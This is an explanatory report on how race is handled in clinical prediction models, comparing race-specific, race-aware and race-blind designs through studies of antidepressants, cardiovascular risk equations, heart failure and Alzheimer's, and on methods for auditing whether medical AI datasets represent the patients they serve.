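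Ma and colleagues think the model was less accurate for Hispanic women because some of their depression was missed or unrecorded. Only 57.4% of Hispanic women at the hospital had a depression screening score on file, compared with 67.9% of all women. The model did equally well for women with private insurance and those with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, which makes income a less likely explanation.

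Missed screening can't explain the gap in the survey, where the outcome came from the women's own answers to two questions about their mood. Hispanic women may have been less willing to report depression in the survey too, but the gap there was larger for Black women, who had no such disadvantage in the hospital data.

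## Separate models for each racial group or one model for all

Rebalancing changes which patients a model learns from, but developers can also keep all the patients and change how the model uses their race. They can train a race-specific model on each group's members. Or they can train a single model on everyone, which is race-aware if race is one of its inputs, alongside facts such as age and blood pressure, and race-blind if race is left out.

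### What each design can learn, and how it fails

With one predictor and two groups, A and B, the simplest versions of the three designs are:

race-blind: prediction = a + b × predictor

race-aware: prediction = a + b × predictor + c × (1 for group B, 0 for group A)

race-specific: prediction = a + b × predictor, with separate values of a and b for each group

The extra term in the race-aware model raises or lowers every prediction for group B by the same amount. This is enough if B has a higher overall rate of disease but the predictor works the same way in both groups. It would do nothing in the earlier example, where c would be zero because the groups had different slopes but the same average outcome.

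To fix that example, the race-aware model needs an interaction, a term that lets the slope depend on race. An ordinary linear model with an interaction between race and every other predictor makes exactly the same predictions as two race-specific models. Developers can also choose something in between by including the interactions but shrinking them towards zero unless the data clearly support them. Neural networks and decision trees can learn interactions without developers specifying them, but only if the training data include enough people from group B.

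Race-specific models need the most data, because each group must have enough cases of the outcome to train its own model. The number needed depends on how many predictors the model uses and how much the groups differ, as the earlier calculation showed. With too few cases, a small group's model will pick up chance patterns, which may produce very different predictions for two patients who differ only in race. Doctors also need to know a patient's race to choose a model, but American health records often lack it, and someone with one Black and one White parent has no obvious model.

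A race-aware model can learn patterns that the groups share, so it works better for a small group than a race-specific model does. But both kinds of model will use race to predict whatever the records contain, including any label bias.

A race-blind model doesn't need a patient's race to make predictions, though its developers still need racial labels to check its accuracy in each group. It fails when the groups differ in ways its other inputs don't capture. Leaving race out of the inputs also doesn't guarantee that a model ignores it, as the chest X-ray experiments showed.

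### The argument over race as an input

Critics of race-based models argue that race stands in for things that developers should measure directly. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, by Were, Li and colleagues (2025), makes this case, arguing that differences between racial groups often reflect social, economic and environmental influences missing from the data. If Black patients in a city have worse outcomes only because they are poorer on average, a model that uses race instead of income will overestimate a wealthy Black patient's risk and underestimate a poor White patient's.

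Adding social information can improve predictions. Were and colleagues cite a model for predicting hospital deaths that became more accurate for Black patients when its developers added data such as location, income, wealth, language and education. They recommend that developers always ask whether such data could supplement or replace race.

Defenders of race as an input reply that these data are often missing, and that removing race doesn't supply them. In the colorectal cancer study described earlier, the race-blind model underestimated risk for Black participants because family history was less informative for them. Similar differences may exist in dementia, since Maryland Today's *Researchers Develop AI Tool to ID Dementia Risk* (2026) reports that high blood pressure and diabetes are stronger predictors in Black populations. A race-blind model would tend to average out such differences.

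Were and colleagues accept that discarding race can sometimes do more harm than keeping it. Their rule is to include race only when it can make a model fairer and developers clearly understand what it represents in the data. The rule is hard to satisfy. The colorectal cancer researchers had a plausible explanation for the weak family history signal but couldn't confirm it, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid an adjustment that corrects an underestimate of Black participants' risk.

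Evidence from existing tools doesn't consistently favor either side. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023) reviewed 17 studies of how algorithms affect disparities. Three studies found that tools with race or ethnicity as an input reduced disparities. One of these tools was a revised system for allocating kidneys, whose designers had included the input to reduce disparities. But the review also describes race-based formulas for kidney and lung function that perpetuated or worsened disparities.

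Race-blind tools had equally mixed results. Before US transplant centers adopted a race-blind score for allocating lungs, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of White patients on the waiting list died or became too sick for surgery within three years. Afterwards, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. But four race-blind illness-severity scores overestimated deaths among Black patients compared with White patients. Hospitals had considered using such scores to ration care in a crisis, when an overestimate could lead them to deny a patient a ventilator.

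Most of the 17 studies applied algorithms to old records without observing what doctors did with the results, and Tipton and colleagues rated none of them as having a low risk of bias. The lung comparison was before-and-after, so other changes in transplant care may have contributed. Still, the varied results suggest that an algorithm's purpose and the outcome it predicts matter at least as much as whether it uses race. One race-blind algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. It predicted lower costs for Black patients than for White patients with the same health needs. Adding race would not have fixed this, because cost was a poor measure of need.

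American medicine has been moving towards race-blind tools. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have abandoned race-based tools. The movement is not unanimous, and *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) gives hospital leaders criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry in a model.

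### Choosing antidepressants at George Mason University

Researchers at George Mason University have compared race-specific and general models for choosing an antidepressant. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* (Alemi, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tool that asks people with depression about their medical history and recommends a drug. The researchers built the tool's general models from the insurance claims of 3.7 million American patients. For each drug, they used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, to find which items in a patient's history best predicted the response.

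They then studied African American participants in All of Us, the NIH database used in the breast cancer study. For each drug, they compared two models of how these participants responded. The general model used the predictors that had worked in the insurance data, while the African-American-specific model used predictors chosen from African American participants' own records. The comparison therefore tests the choice of predictors, not whether a separate model does better than a pooled one with the same inputs.

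The measure of accuracy was McFadden's R²:

McFadden's R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model ÷ log-likelihood of a model with no predictors)

Log-likelihood measures how probable the observed outcomes are under a model's predictions. A model that predicts the average chance of responding for everyone scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. Alemi and colleagues call this score the percentage of variation explained.

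| Drug | Courses of treatment | General model | African-American-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nortriptyline | 804 | 9% | 30% |
| Escitalopram | 2,031 | 15% | 19% |
| Doxepin | 438 | 9% | 12% |
| Amitriptyline | 1,984 | 5% | 7% |
| Fluoxetine | 1,984 | 5% | 7% |
| Mirtazapine | 1,724 | 7% | 9% |
| Bupropion | 2,658 | 13% | 12% |
| Duloxetine | 2,590 | 13% | 12% |
| Trazodone | 4,463 | 2% | 1% |
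| Sertraline | 3,596 | 17% | 15% |
| Citalopram | 2,393 | 23% | 19% |
| Venlafaxine | 1,448 | 22% | 18% |
| Other drugs and combinations | 523 | 24% | 16% |
| Paroxetine | 868 | 28% | 16% |

According to the paper's text, the African-American-specific model did better in four of the 14 categories (nortriptyline, amitriptyline, fluoxetine and trazodone) and the general model did better in the other ten. But in the paper's table, the African-American-specific model is ahead for six drugs and behind for eight categories, including trazodone. The table also has identical figures for amitriptyline and fluoxetine, including the number of patients who responded, which looks like a copying error.

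Averaged over the 14 categories, both models score about 14%. The three largest differences, for nortriptyline, paroxetine and the "other" category, are all in categories with fewer than 900 courses of treatment, and two of the three favor the general model. In categories with more than 1,000 courses, the models differ by at most four percentage points. Chance would produce roughly this pattern if neither approach were better overall. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so it is hard to conclude more.

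The way the researchers chose predictors could also have inflated the nortriptyline result. Their procedure selected from as many as 1,000 items in a patient's history. If all 1,000 were useless and unrelated to each other, about 50 would pass the usual 5% significance test by luck, and a model built from those 50 would score about 27% on the same 804 courses of treatment. It would be worthless on new patients. The general model's result could not be inflated this way because its predictors came from different patients.

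Alemi and colleagues tested their original general models on data held back from training, but they describe no such test for this comparison. If the lack of one had given the African-American-specific models a large advantage, it would have helped them for nearly every drug, but they did worse than the general models in more than half the categories. The selection procedure may have kept too few predictors for luck to matter much. The nortriptyline result is worth testing in new patients, but it isn't yet a good reason to prescribe differently.

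A January 2026 paper from George Mason University reported that race-specific models did better for every drug studied. The university announced the research in February and warned that AI-driven treatment may overlook the needs of African Americans with depression (George Mason University, 2026). The difference from the 2025 result is unexplained.

More data could explain the result, since a race-specific model gains a lot from additional members of its own group. So could a change in the general model. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the tool whose models were trained on All of Us data, covering 58,446 participants with depression and 466,752 courses of treatment, instead of on insurance claims. Scoring models on the same patients who supplied their predictors would also tend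 to make the race-specific models win in every group, even if the groups did not really differ.

### What stopping an antidepressant measures

Neither the insurance claims nor All of Us records whether patients recovered from depression, so the George Mason researchers counted a drug as a failure if the patient stopped taking it within about ten weeks and as a success if the patient continued. Alemi and colleagues support this measure with data from STAR*D, a large American depression study that recorded both symptoms and drug use. In that study, stopping early distinguished patients who did not recover from those who did with a C-statistic of 0.93.

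That strongly supports the measure within a research study, where staff follow patients closely. In ordinary care, someone may stop taking a drug because they lost their insurance, couldn't get an appointment or moved to a clinic outside the database. Alemi and colleagues argue that abandoning a drug shows it was the wrong choice, whatever the reason. This makes sense when the reason is a side effect, but not when another drug would have been just as hard to obtain. If such interruptions are more common among African Americans, a race-specific model will partly learn to predict loss of access to care, which will look like a difference in how well the drugs work.

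A trial of a different tool suggests that continuing a drug doesn't always mean feeling better. Psychiatric News' *patients are more likely to continue antidepressants chosen by a decision support* reports on 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom. A program called PETRUSHKA helped choose treatment for some of them, and 17% of this group had stopped their drug after eight weeks, compared with 27% of those who received usual care. However, one comparison of self-reported depression found no significant difference between the groups.

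The George Mason tool has another weakness that a separate model for each race would not address. Shawon and colleagues tested it on 500 conversations with simulated patients who varied in health literacy, the ability to understand and describe medical matters. The tool's top match for what patients described was the correct medical term only 47.6% of the time when they had limited health literacy, compared with 81.9% when they had the highest level. Its recommendations also became less accurate as health literacy fell. A race-specific model that receives the wrong medical history will give poor advice even if its weights are right for the group.

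### From the pooled cohort equations to PREVENT

Cardiologists have used race-specific models on a much larger scale. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published the pooled cohort equations in 2013. Despite the name, there is a separate equation for each of four groups: Black women, White women, Black men and White men. Each one calculates risk from age, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes:

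ten-year risk = 1 − S^exp(score − average score)

The score adds up a person's risk factors, each multiplied by a weight for that person's group. S is the chance that a group member with an average score will go ten years without a heart attack or stroke. Take a 55-year-old who doesn't smoke or have diabetes, with total cholesterol of 213 mg/dL, HDL ("good") cholesterol of 50 mg/dL and untreated systolic blood pressure of 120. The equations give a risk of 6.1% for a Black man, 5.3% for a White man, 3.0% for a Black woman and 2.1% for a White woman.

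The developers fitted the equations to 11,240 White women and 9,098 White men, but only 2,641 Black women and 1,647 Black men. The smaller samples seem to have affected the weights for smoking. In the equation for White men, smoking multiplies the underlying rate of heart attack and stroke by 3.4 at age 40 but by only 1.1 at age 75. In the equation for Black men, it multiplies the rate by 1.7 at every age. That equation has no term for how the effect of smoking changes with age, probably because 1,647 men were too few to show a change, rather than because smoking harms Black and White men so differently.

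Yadlowsky, Hayward and colleagues (2018) found in *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations* that the original equations gave about a third of eligible Black adults a risk estimate either below 70% or above 250% of the estimate for a White adult with identical risk factors. They replaced the four race-specific equations with two race-aware ones, one for women and one for men, in which race was an input that could interact with the other predictors. Accuracy improved in every group, but the researchers also used newer data, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the change of design.

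The 2013 equations also had no version for people who were neither Black nor White. The guideline that introduced them suggested using the White equations for other groups, so a patient of Chinese or Mexican descent could get a risk estimate based only on data from White people.

The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations don't use race. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, fitted them to about 3.3 million adults and tested them on another 3.3 million. Women and men still have separate equations. The inputs now include kidney function, and doctors can add long-term blood sugar, protein in the urine and a deprivation index for the patient's ZIP code. In the test data, the C-statistic for all cardiovascular disease was 0.794 for women and 0.757 for men. The American guideline on high blood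 pressure adopted PREVENT in 2025.

The deprivation index follows the critics' advice to measure social conditions directly, though it describes a person's neighborhood rather than the person. PREVENT's good overall results do not show that removing race improved predictions, because its developers also had over a hundred times as many participants, more recent data and extra inputs. To isolate the effect of removing race, they would have to fit the same equations to the same people with and without race, then compare calibration in each racial group.

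The change also affects who gets treatment. *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) estimated that PREVENT would reduce the number of Americans taking or eligible for statins by 14.3 million if treatment thresholds stayed the same. These changes would affect a larger share of Black adults than of White adults. Some of the reduction corrects a mistake, because the old equations often overestimated risk, as they did for Black men in Southern California. But statins also help people at moderate risk, and the researchers projected 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes over ten years. Guideline writers can avoid many of these by lowering the treatment threshold, which is a separate decision from whether to include race in the equation.

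### Race-specific models of heart failure

Race-specific models still have supporters in cardiology. In *Development and Validation of Machine Learning-Based Race-Specific Models*, Segar, Jaeger and colleagues (2021) predicted who would develop heart failure within ten years. They trained a model for Black adults on the Jackson Heart Study and a model for White adults on the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities study. Both models predicted heart failure better than older risk scores.

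The most important predictor in both groups was a blood marker of strain on the heart. Among the other predictors, measures of blood sugar and socioeconomic factors ranked higher for Black adults, whereas existing heart disease and traditional risk factors ranked higher for White adults. If these differences are real, a single set of weights would predict poorly for one or both groups.

These differences may not all be between racial groups, because the two studies also differed in location and questionnaires. Socioeconomic factors could matter more in Jackson because of local conditions. The new models beat older scores, but they also had more inputs and a more flexible method, so the comparison doesn't show that separate models are better. A single race-aware model with the same advantages might have done just as well, and it could have learned from both studies at once.

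### Alzheimer's disease in veterans

Readers can easily mistake good results from separate models for evidence that separation helped, as a large study of American veterans shows. The study, *Early prediction of Alzheimer's disease using longitudinal electronic health records* (Li, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), analysed the records of 61,537 veterans with an Alzheimer's diagnosis and 234,105 without dementia, almost all of them men. The researchers counted how often 122 words and phrases linked to cognitive decline, such as "memory" and "getting lost", appeared in the clinical notes. They used the counts to train random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

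They trained one model on the whole cohort and others on single racial or ethnic groups:

| Training and test group | AUC ten years before diagnosis | AUC one day before diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cohort | 0.577 | 0.861 |
| White | 0.579 | 0.862 |
| Black | 0.564 | 0.867 |
| Hispanic | 0.633 | 0.873 |

One day before an Alzheimer's diagnosis, the model for White veterans had an AUC of 0.862 and the model for Black veterans had an AUC of 0.867. Both are slightly higher than the whole-cohort model's 0.861, but each model was tested on a different set of patients. To find out whether Black veterans benefit from their own model, the researchers would need to test the whole-cohort model on Black veterans alone. Its AUC for them could be 0.85 or 0.88 without changing the published comparison. The Hispanic model's higher figure ten years before diagnosis has the same problem, because Alzheimer's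 may be easier to predict from the notes of Hispanic veterans.

The differences one day before diagnosis are also small. If the model for Black veterans was tested on a fifth of them, as in the main experiment, its test set included about 1,400 people with Alzheimer's. Its AUC would then have a margin of error of about 0.013, about twice the gap between 0.867 and 0.861.

The study could not show one possible benefit of using race as an input. The researchers matched each veteran with Alzheimer's to up to four veterans of the same race, age and sex who did not have the disease. This made Alzheimer's about equally common among the Black and White veterans in the data (22% and 20%), regardless of the true rates. A race-aware model therefore could not learn from these data that one group has a higher overall risk, which is the kind of difference that race as an input captures most easily.

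The models relied on somewhat different words. "Pain" was among the ten most important for White veterans, while "getting lost" was prominent for Black veterans. These rankings are a weak reason to build separate models. When several words carry similar information, a random forest can rank any of them first, and the order can change with the sample. The data included nearly eight times as many White veterans as Black veterans, which alone could produce different lists. Doctors may also describe the same symptoms differently in different patients.

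Li, Berlowitz and colleagues already have the data for a proper comparison. They could train race-specific, race-aware and race-blind models on the same veterans, then test all three on the same held-out Black veterans and, separately, on the same held-out White veterans. They could also repeat the race-blind training with a random sample no larger than the Black group.

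## Measuring whether a dataset represents the patients it will serve

Developers of any model need to know how closely its data match the patients it will serve. An audit starts by defining the target population precisely enough to count it. The auditor then chooses characteristics that could affect the model, such as race, age, sex or type of scanner, and compares each group's share of the dataset with its share of the target population. Finally, the auditor finds out at what stage any missing people were lost, because a group that never reached the clinic needs a different remedy from one that researchers removed while cleaning the data.

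*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends similar steps and adds that when a dataset is enriched with rare cases, developers should report results for those cases separately, because the overall average doesn't reflect results for ordinary patients.

### The participation-to-prevalence ratio

The usual way to compare shares comes from clinical trials:

participation-to-prevalence ratio = group's share of participants ÷ group's share of people with the disease

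If a group makes up 5% of a study's participants and 20% of patients, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25. The study enrolled a quarter as many members of the group as a proportional sample would have. Researchers commonly call a ratio below 0.8 under-representation and a ratio above 1.2 over-representation. Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*, describe the 0.8 to 1.2 range as "somewhat ad hoc".

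In the example, everyone outside the group makes up 95% of participants and 80% of patients, a ratio of 1.19, so an auditor who checked only the majority would find nothing wrong. In a small study, the ratio can fall outside the range by chance, even when recruitment is unbiased. If a group makes up 10% of patients, this happens in about 40% of random samples of 100. The ratio also doesn't reflect absolute numbers. A group that makes up 2% of patients can have a ratio of exactly 1 in a dataset of 500, but that is only ten people, too few to train or test a model on.

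Whitney and colleagues use a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which covers all the groups at once. It compares the dataset's shares and the target population's shares with the average of the two:

distance = √(½ × D(dataset, average) + ½ × D(target, average))

D(S, M) is the sum, over all groups, of S × log₂(S ÷ M), where S is a group's share in the dataset or target population and M is the average of its shares in the two. The distance is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For the example above it is 0.20. It would also be 0.20 if the group made up 20% of participants and 5% of patients, so auditors need the ratios to see which group is underrepresented.

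### Census, disease or clinic

The result depends on which population the auditor puts in the denominator. For this reason, *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) uses the terms over- and underrepresentation only in relation to a named reference. Suppose that 12% of the patients in a glaucoma dataset are Black:

| Comparison population | Black share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| US population, 2020 census | 12.4% | 0.97 |
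| Americans with glaucoma | 22.9% | 0.52 |
| Glaucoma patients at an imaginary city clinic | 40% | 0.30 |

*Racial and ethnic representation in systemic sclerosis clinical trials* uses this census share. The glaucoma share comes from *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery*, which estimated it from claims to Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. The same dataset looks almost perfectly representative of the country but has only about half the expected share of Black glaucoma patients.

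A dataset should be compared with the population its tool is meant to serve, such as the general public for a general screening tool or people with glaucoma for a tool that tracks the disease. But disease figures count only diagnosed cases. Suppose a dataset is 10% Black, and Black people make up 20% of diagnosed patients but 25% of everyone who has the disease. The ratio of the dataset's Black share to the patient share is 0.5 for diagnosed patients but 0.4 for everyone with the disease, so missed diagnoses make the dataset look more representative than it is.

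A clinic's own records are the best comparison for a tool that only that clinic will use. They can also help show whether recruiters are passing over eligible patients. *Demographic representation in clinical trials for cell-based therapy* compared participants in eight trials, all of which had enrolled patients at the University of Miami Health System, with everyone the system had treated for the same diseases between 2007 and 2017. This comparison can't reveal barriers that keep people out of the health system altogether, since those people are missing from both sets of figures. *Are older adult research participants representative of the general population?* instead used census figures, with and without weighting by zip code. The weighting brings the comparison closer to the local population, and census figures include people who aren't patients.

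Sometimes an auditor can't choose the right comparison population because developers haven't said whom a tool is for. *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* examined the participants behind hundreds of rules and scores that doctors use. It found a larger share of White participants and a smaller share of Latino participants than in the US population. The researchers acknowledge that different tools may suit different populations, but they used the national figures for all of them because neither the papers nor a popular website of medical calculators consistently stated the intended patients. Older Americans are more often White than younger ones, so some of the apparent excess of White participants could be appropriate for tools meant for older people.

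Missing race or ethnicity data can distort any of these comparisons. Whitney and colleagues studied the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, a public collection of scans for developing COVID-19 AI, which held images from more than 40,000 patients by August 2022. They compared all its patients with the census, and compared the patients who had tested positive with national case counts. Ethnicity matched much more closely in the first comparison than in the second. But ethnicity was missing for over 40% of the national cases, so this difference may not mean that the collection represented Americans in general better than it represented Americans with COVID-19.

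Missing race entries can produce a large distance by themselves if they count as a category. For example, two datasets might both be 80% White and 20% Black among patients whose race is known, but race might be missing for 10% of patients in one and 40% in the other. The distance between them would be 0.30, which is more than the 0.20 in the earlier example, where a group had only a quarter of its proper share. Leaving out patients whose race is missing avoids this problem but assumes that race is missing equally often in every group, which is not true of American health records.

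### Groups that broad categories hide

A broad category can have a satisfactory ratio even when a group within it is underrepresented. *Twenty years of participation of racialised groups in type 2 diabetes* calculates one ratio for White participants and another for all racialised groups together. Suppose the racialised groups are Black and South Asian people, each making up 20% of people with type 2 diabetes. A trial whose participants are 10% Black and 30% South Asian would have a combined ratio of 1, but the ratio would be 0.5 for Black participants and 1.5 for South Asian participants.

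Researchers often merge groups for practical reasons. *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* combined Asian and Pacific Islander patients because national cancer statistics do the same and because few trials reported Pacific Islander participants consistently. Merging the groups makes the ratio more stable, but a trial with no Pacific Islander participants could still count as representative.

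Checking one characteristic at a time can also hide a gap. Suppose 20% of a target population is Black and half of each racial group is female, so Black women make up 10% of the population. A dataset of 1,000 people with 200 Black patients and 500 women matches the population on both race and sex. But if only 20 of the Black patients are women, Black women make up 2% of the dataset, a ratio of 0.2. Such combinations can matter, as they did for the heart failure model described earlier, which was least accurate for younger Black patients, especially women.

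Auditors can't check every combination of patient characteristics. Seven racial categories, two sexes and five age bands give 70 groups, and a dataset of 1,000 people would have an average of about 14 in each. Auditors therefore have to decide beforehand which combinations are most likely to matter for the disease and the tool.

### Following patients through the exclusions

A dataset can start out representative and become less so as researchers remove patients. Medical papers often include a flow diagram of how many people remained after each exclusion, but it rarely shows who they were. In *Equiflow*, Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) present free software that adds this information, building on a type of diagram they proposed for AI datasets in 2024. At each step, the diagram shows the racial mix, age and other chosen characteristics of the remaining patients, with missing values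 as a separate category.

They demonstrated it on an American intensive care database with an imaginary study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study needed patients who had a result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage:

| | All patients | No known heart disease | Sepsis | Troponin result on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 126,750 | 117,489 | 17,161 | 1,094 |
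| White | 77.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 85.3% |
| African American | 11.6% | 11.3% | 10.5% | 9.3% |
| Hispanic | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Average age | 62.8 | 62.5 | 64.6 | 69.1 |

Restricting the data to patients with sepsis removed 100,000 patients but hardly changed the racial mix. Requiring a troponin result cut the Hispanic share by three-quarters and left only 11 Hispanic patients. If a paper described only the final 1,094 patients, readers could not tell how each step had changed the racial mix.

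Ellen and colleagues link the change to known differences in who receives heart tests. They cite a study of over 37 million emergency department visits in which Hispanic patients' odds of getting a troponin test were 0.92 times those of White patients. A difference of that size would have lowered the Hispanic share only from 3.9% to about 3.6%. In the sepsis data, 7.0% of White patients had a troponin result but only 1.7% of Hispanic patients did, so something else must have contributed. The database covers more than 200 hospitals, and those that recorded troponin may have treated few Hispanic patients. Breaking down the exclusions by hospital would help settle this.

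The software measures each change with a standardized difference, which for a single group is the change in its share divided by a typical standard deviation:

standardized difference = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ 2)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the group's shares before and after the exclusion. Ellen and colleagues suggest that a value above 0.1 may be meaningful and note that 0.2 is conventionally called a small effect. The final step gives a value of about 0.19 both for the White share, which rose from 78.0% to 85.3%, and for the Hispanic share, which fell from 3.9% to 1.0%. The ratio of the new share to the old one is 1.09 for White patients but 0.26 for Hispanic patients. An auditor who relied on the conventional labels could therefore dismiss the loss of most of a minority group as a small effect.

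A second example, from a Boston hospital's intensive care records, began with 94,458 stays and ended with 61,360 patients. No standardized difference exceeded 0.07, and Ellen and colleagues present this as a case where exclusions did little to change the sample. But they tracked age, sex, insurance and deaths, not race, so the example doesn't show whether the racial mix was just as stable.

Flow diagrams also start with the people already in a database. Finding out who never entered it requires a comparison with an outside population.

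### Judging a dataset by the accuracy it produces

The experiments in earlier sections show that a group's share of the data is an unreliable guide to how well a model works for it. Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, therefore propose judging a dataset by the accuracy of the models it produces. In its practical form, their measure is a subtraction:

predictive representativity for a group = accuracy in the group − accuracy in the whole population

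Accuracy can mean any measure that experts consider important for the task. A dataset passes if, for every measure, the difference stays within a tolerance they set beforehand. The researchers also apply this test to new populations, so a model that passes in one country has to pass again in another.

They tried the idea on HAM10000, a widely used collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions from Australia and Austria. It has no labels for skin tone, but according to earlier work, only about 5% of the images show darker skin. The researchers trained five neural networks on it to distinguish malignant from benign lesions, then tested them on 165 images from Bogotá, Colombia. Of these, 107 showed lesions from people with lighter skin and 58 from people with darker skin. The table gives the results for one of the most accurate networks, ResNet50, with counts worked out from the published rates:

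| Measure | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: malignant lesions that the model flagged | 70 of 79 (0.886) | 15 of 19 (0.789) |
| Specificity: benign lesions that it did not flag | 20 of 28 (0.714) | 23 of 39 (0.590) |
| Precision: flagged lesions that were malignant | 70 of 78 (0.897) | 15 of 31 (0.484) |

Precision for all 165 images was 0.780, so predictive representativity on this measure was about +0.12 for lighter skin and −0.30 for darker skin. All five networks had much lower precision for darker skin. Low precision means more false alarms, although Morales-Forero and colleagues write that it makes the models more likely to mistake cancer for a harmless lesion in darker-skinned people. Missed cancers lower sensitivity, which did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.095). The calculation of that p-value used all the images in each group instead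 of only the malignant ones. Correcting this raises it to about 0.26, so the evidence of a difference is even weaker than reported.

Most of the precision gap arises because about 74% of the lighter-skin lesions in the test images were malignant, compared with 33% of the darker-skin lesions. When fewer lesions are malignant, a larger share of a model's positive results will be false, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If 74% of the darker-skin lesions had been malignant, the model's precision on them would have been 0.84 instead of 0.48, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. The remaining gap of about 0.05 could easily be due to chance in a test this small. A real disadvantage for darker skin is still possible, since ResNet50 did worse on all three measures, but the headline figures greatly exaggerate the evidence for it.

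The researchers also argue that proportional sampling isn't enough, because HAM10000 contains darker skin in proportion to its source population and still failed in Bogotá. But the ordinary ratio would also have signaled the problem if the auditor had compared the dataset with the patients in Bogotá. Darker skin made up 35% of the Bogotá images. If that were typical of patients there, a dataset with 5% darker skin would have a ratio of 0.14. This figure is rough because the Bogotá images are not a random sample.

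Predictive representativity is still a useful addition to an audit, because a composition check can't show whether a gap in the data matters. Measuring it requires a trained model and a test set with reliable diagnoses from each group, so it can't guide the first round of recruitment. The result also depends on the model as much as on the dataset. The five networks were trained on the same images, but their sensitivity for darker skin ranged from 0.737 to 0.947.

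### How often developers report race

Outsiders can't audit a dataset if its developers don't publish its racial make-up. *Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* (D'Amiano, Cheunkarndee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 118 studies of cancer AI published from 2016 to 2021. Sixty-nine reported patients' ages and 60 reported their sex, but only six reported race.

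In those six studies, 88% of the 15,369 participants were White. Three of the studies supplied 91% of the participants, so this percentage is weak evidence about cancer AI as a whole. Two studies used only the categories White and non-White, so 780 of the 1,868 non-White participants are not identified by any more specific group.

Otokiti and colleagues found that few clinical AI studies reported race or ethnicity, which partly reflects where the research took place. Almost a third of the models in their review came from mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Of the 326 studies from outside the United States, 22 reported race or ethnicity, compared with 39 of 70 American ones. (These add up to 396 studies, although the paper gives the total as 390.) American racial categories would make little sense in many of those countries, but their patients may still differ by ethnicity, region or language.

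Reporting also varies by specialty. In leading eye journals, 35.8% of AI studies from 2020 to 2023 gave patients' race, ethnicity or ancestry, according to *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies*. *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets* reports that half of 24 public Alzheimer's datasets had information on ethnicity.

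Products on the market have had a worse record than published research. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for each medical device it authorizes. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a study of 692 AI devices from 1995 to 2023, in which only 3.6% of the summaries mentioned race or ethnicity. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers almost the same devices and gives a similar figure, with 31 of 691 (4.5%) reporting demographic characteristics. In 13 of those 31, fewer than a fifth of participants belonged to a racial or ethnic minority.

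*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, the newest study, found a higher share. Of the 168 devices it covered, all from 2024, 26 (15.5%) had summaries that reported race or ethnicity, about as many as the earlier study found in nearly three decades. Some of the increase could come from differences in how the reviewers counted. Companies may also have collected data on race without putting them in the public summaries, so these figures measure only what doctors and patients can find out.

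### Reporting guidelines and European law

Two sets of guidelines would give auditors most of what they need. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the 29 STANDING Together recommendations for health data used in AI. Eighteen concern the documents that should accompany a dataset. Its creators should describe which groups it contains, which are missing and why, and whom their collection methods may have excluded. They should also explain whether patients reported their own race, whether anyone merged categories, and how many entries are recorded as "unknown" or "other".

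The other 11 recommendations are for developers who use the data. Before testing a tool, they should identify the groups it might serve badly, including groups defined by combinations of traits such as age and sex. They should then justify their choice of data for the intended patients, report any under-representation and explain how they will deal with it. Participants from 25 countries voted on drafts of the recommendations and broadly agreed, but their agreement isn't evidence that following the recommendations makes tools more accurate. Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to prompt investigation rather than serve as a checklist.

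*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) presents a checklist of 27 main items for papers about clinical prediction models. It includes items on the target population, known health inequalities and how representative the data are. Researchers should also describe the flow of participants, compare the people in a later test with those in the original data, and report accuracy for important subgroups. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality. It covers only what a paper reports, so a study of an unrepresentative dataset can satisfy it by describing the problem clearly.

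Researchers may not use a checklist just because it has been published. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* checked nine studies of AI systems that read breast cancer reports. Only one study fully reported how it had addressed fairness, and six didn't mention the subject. Nine studies in one narrow field can't show how well researchers follow TRIPOD+AI in general.

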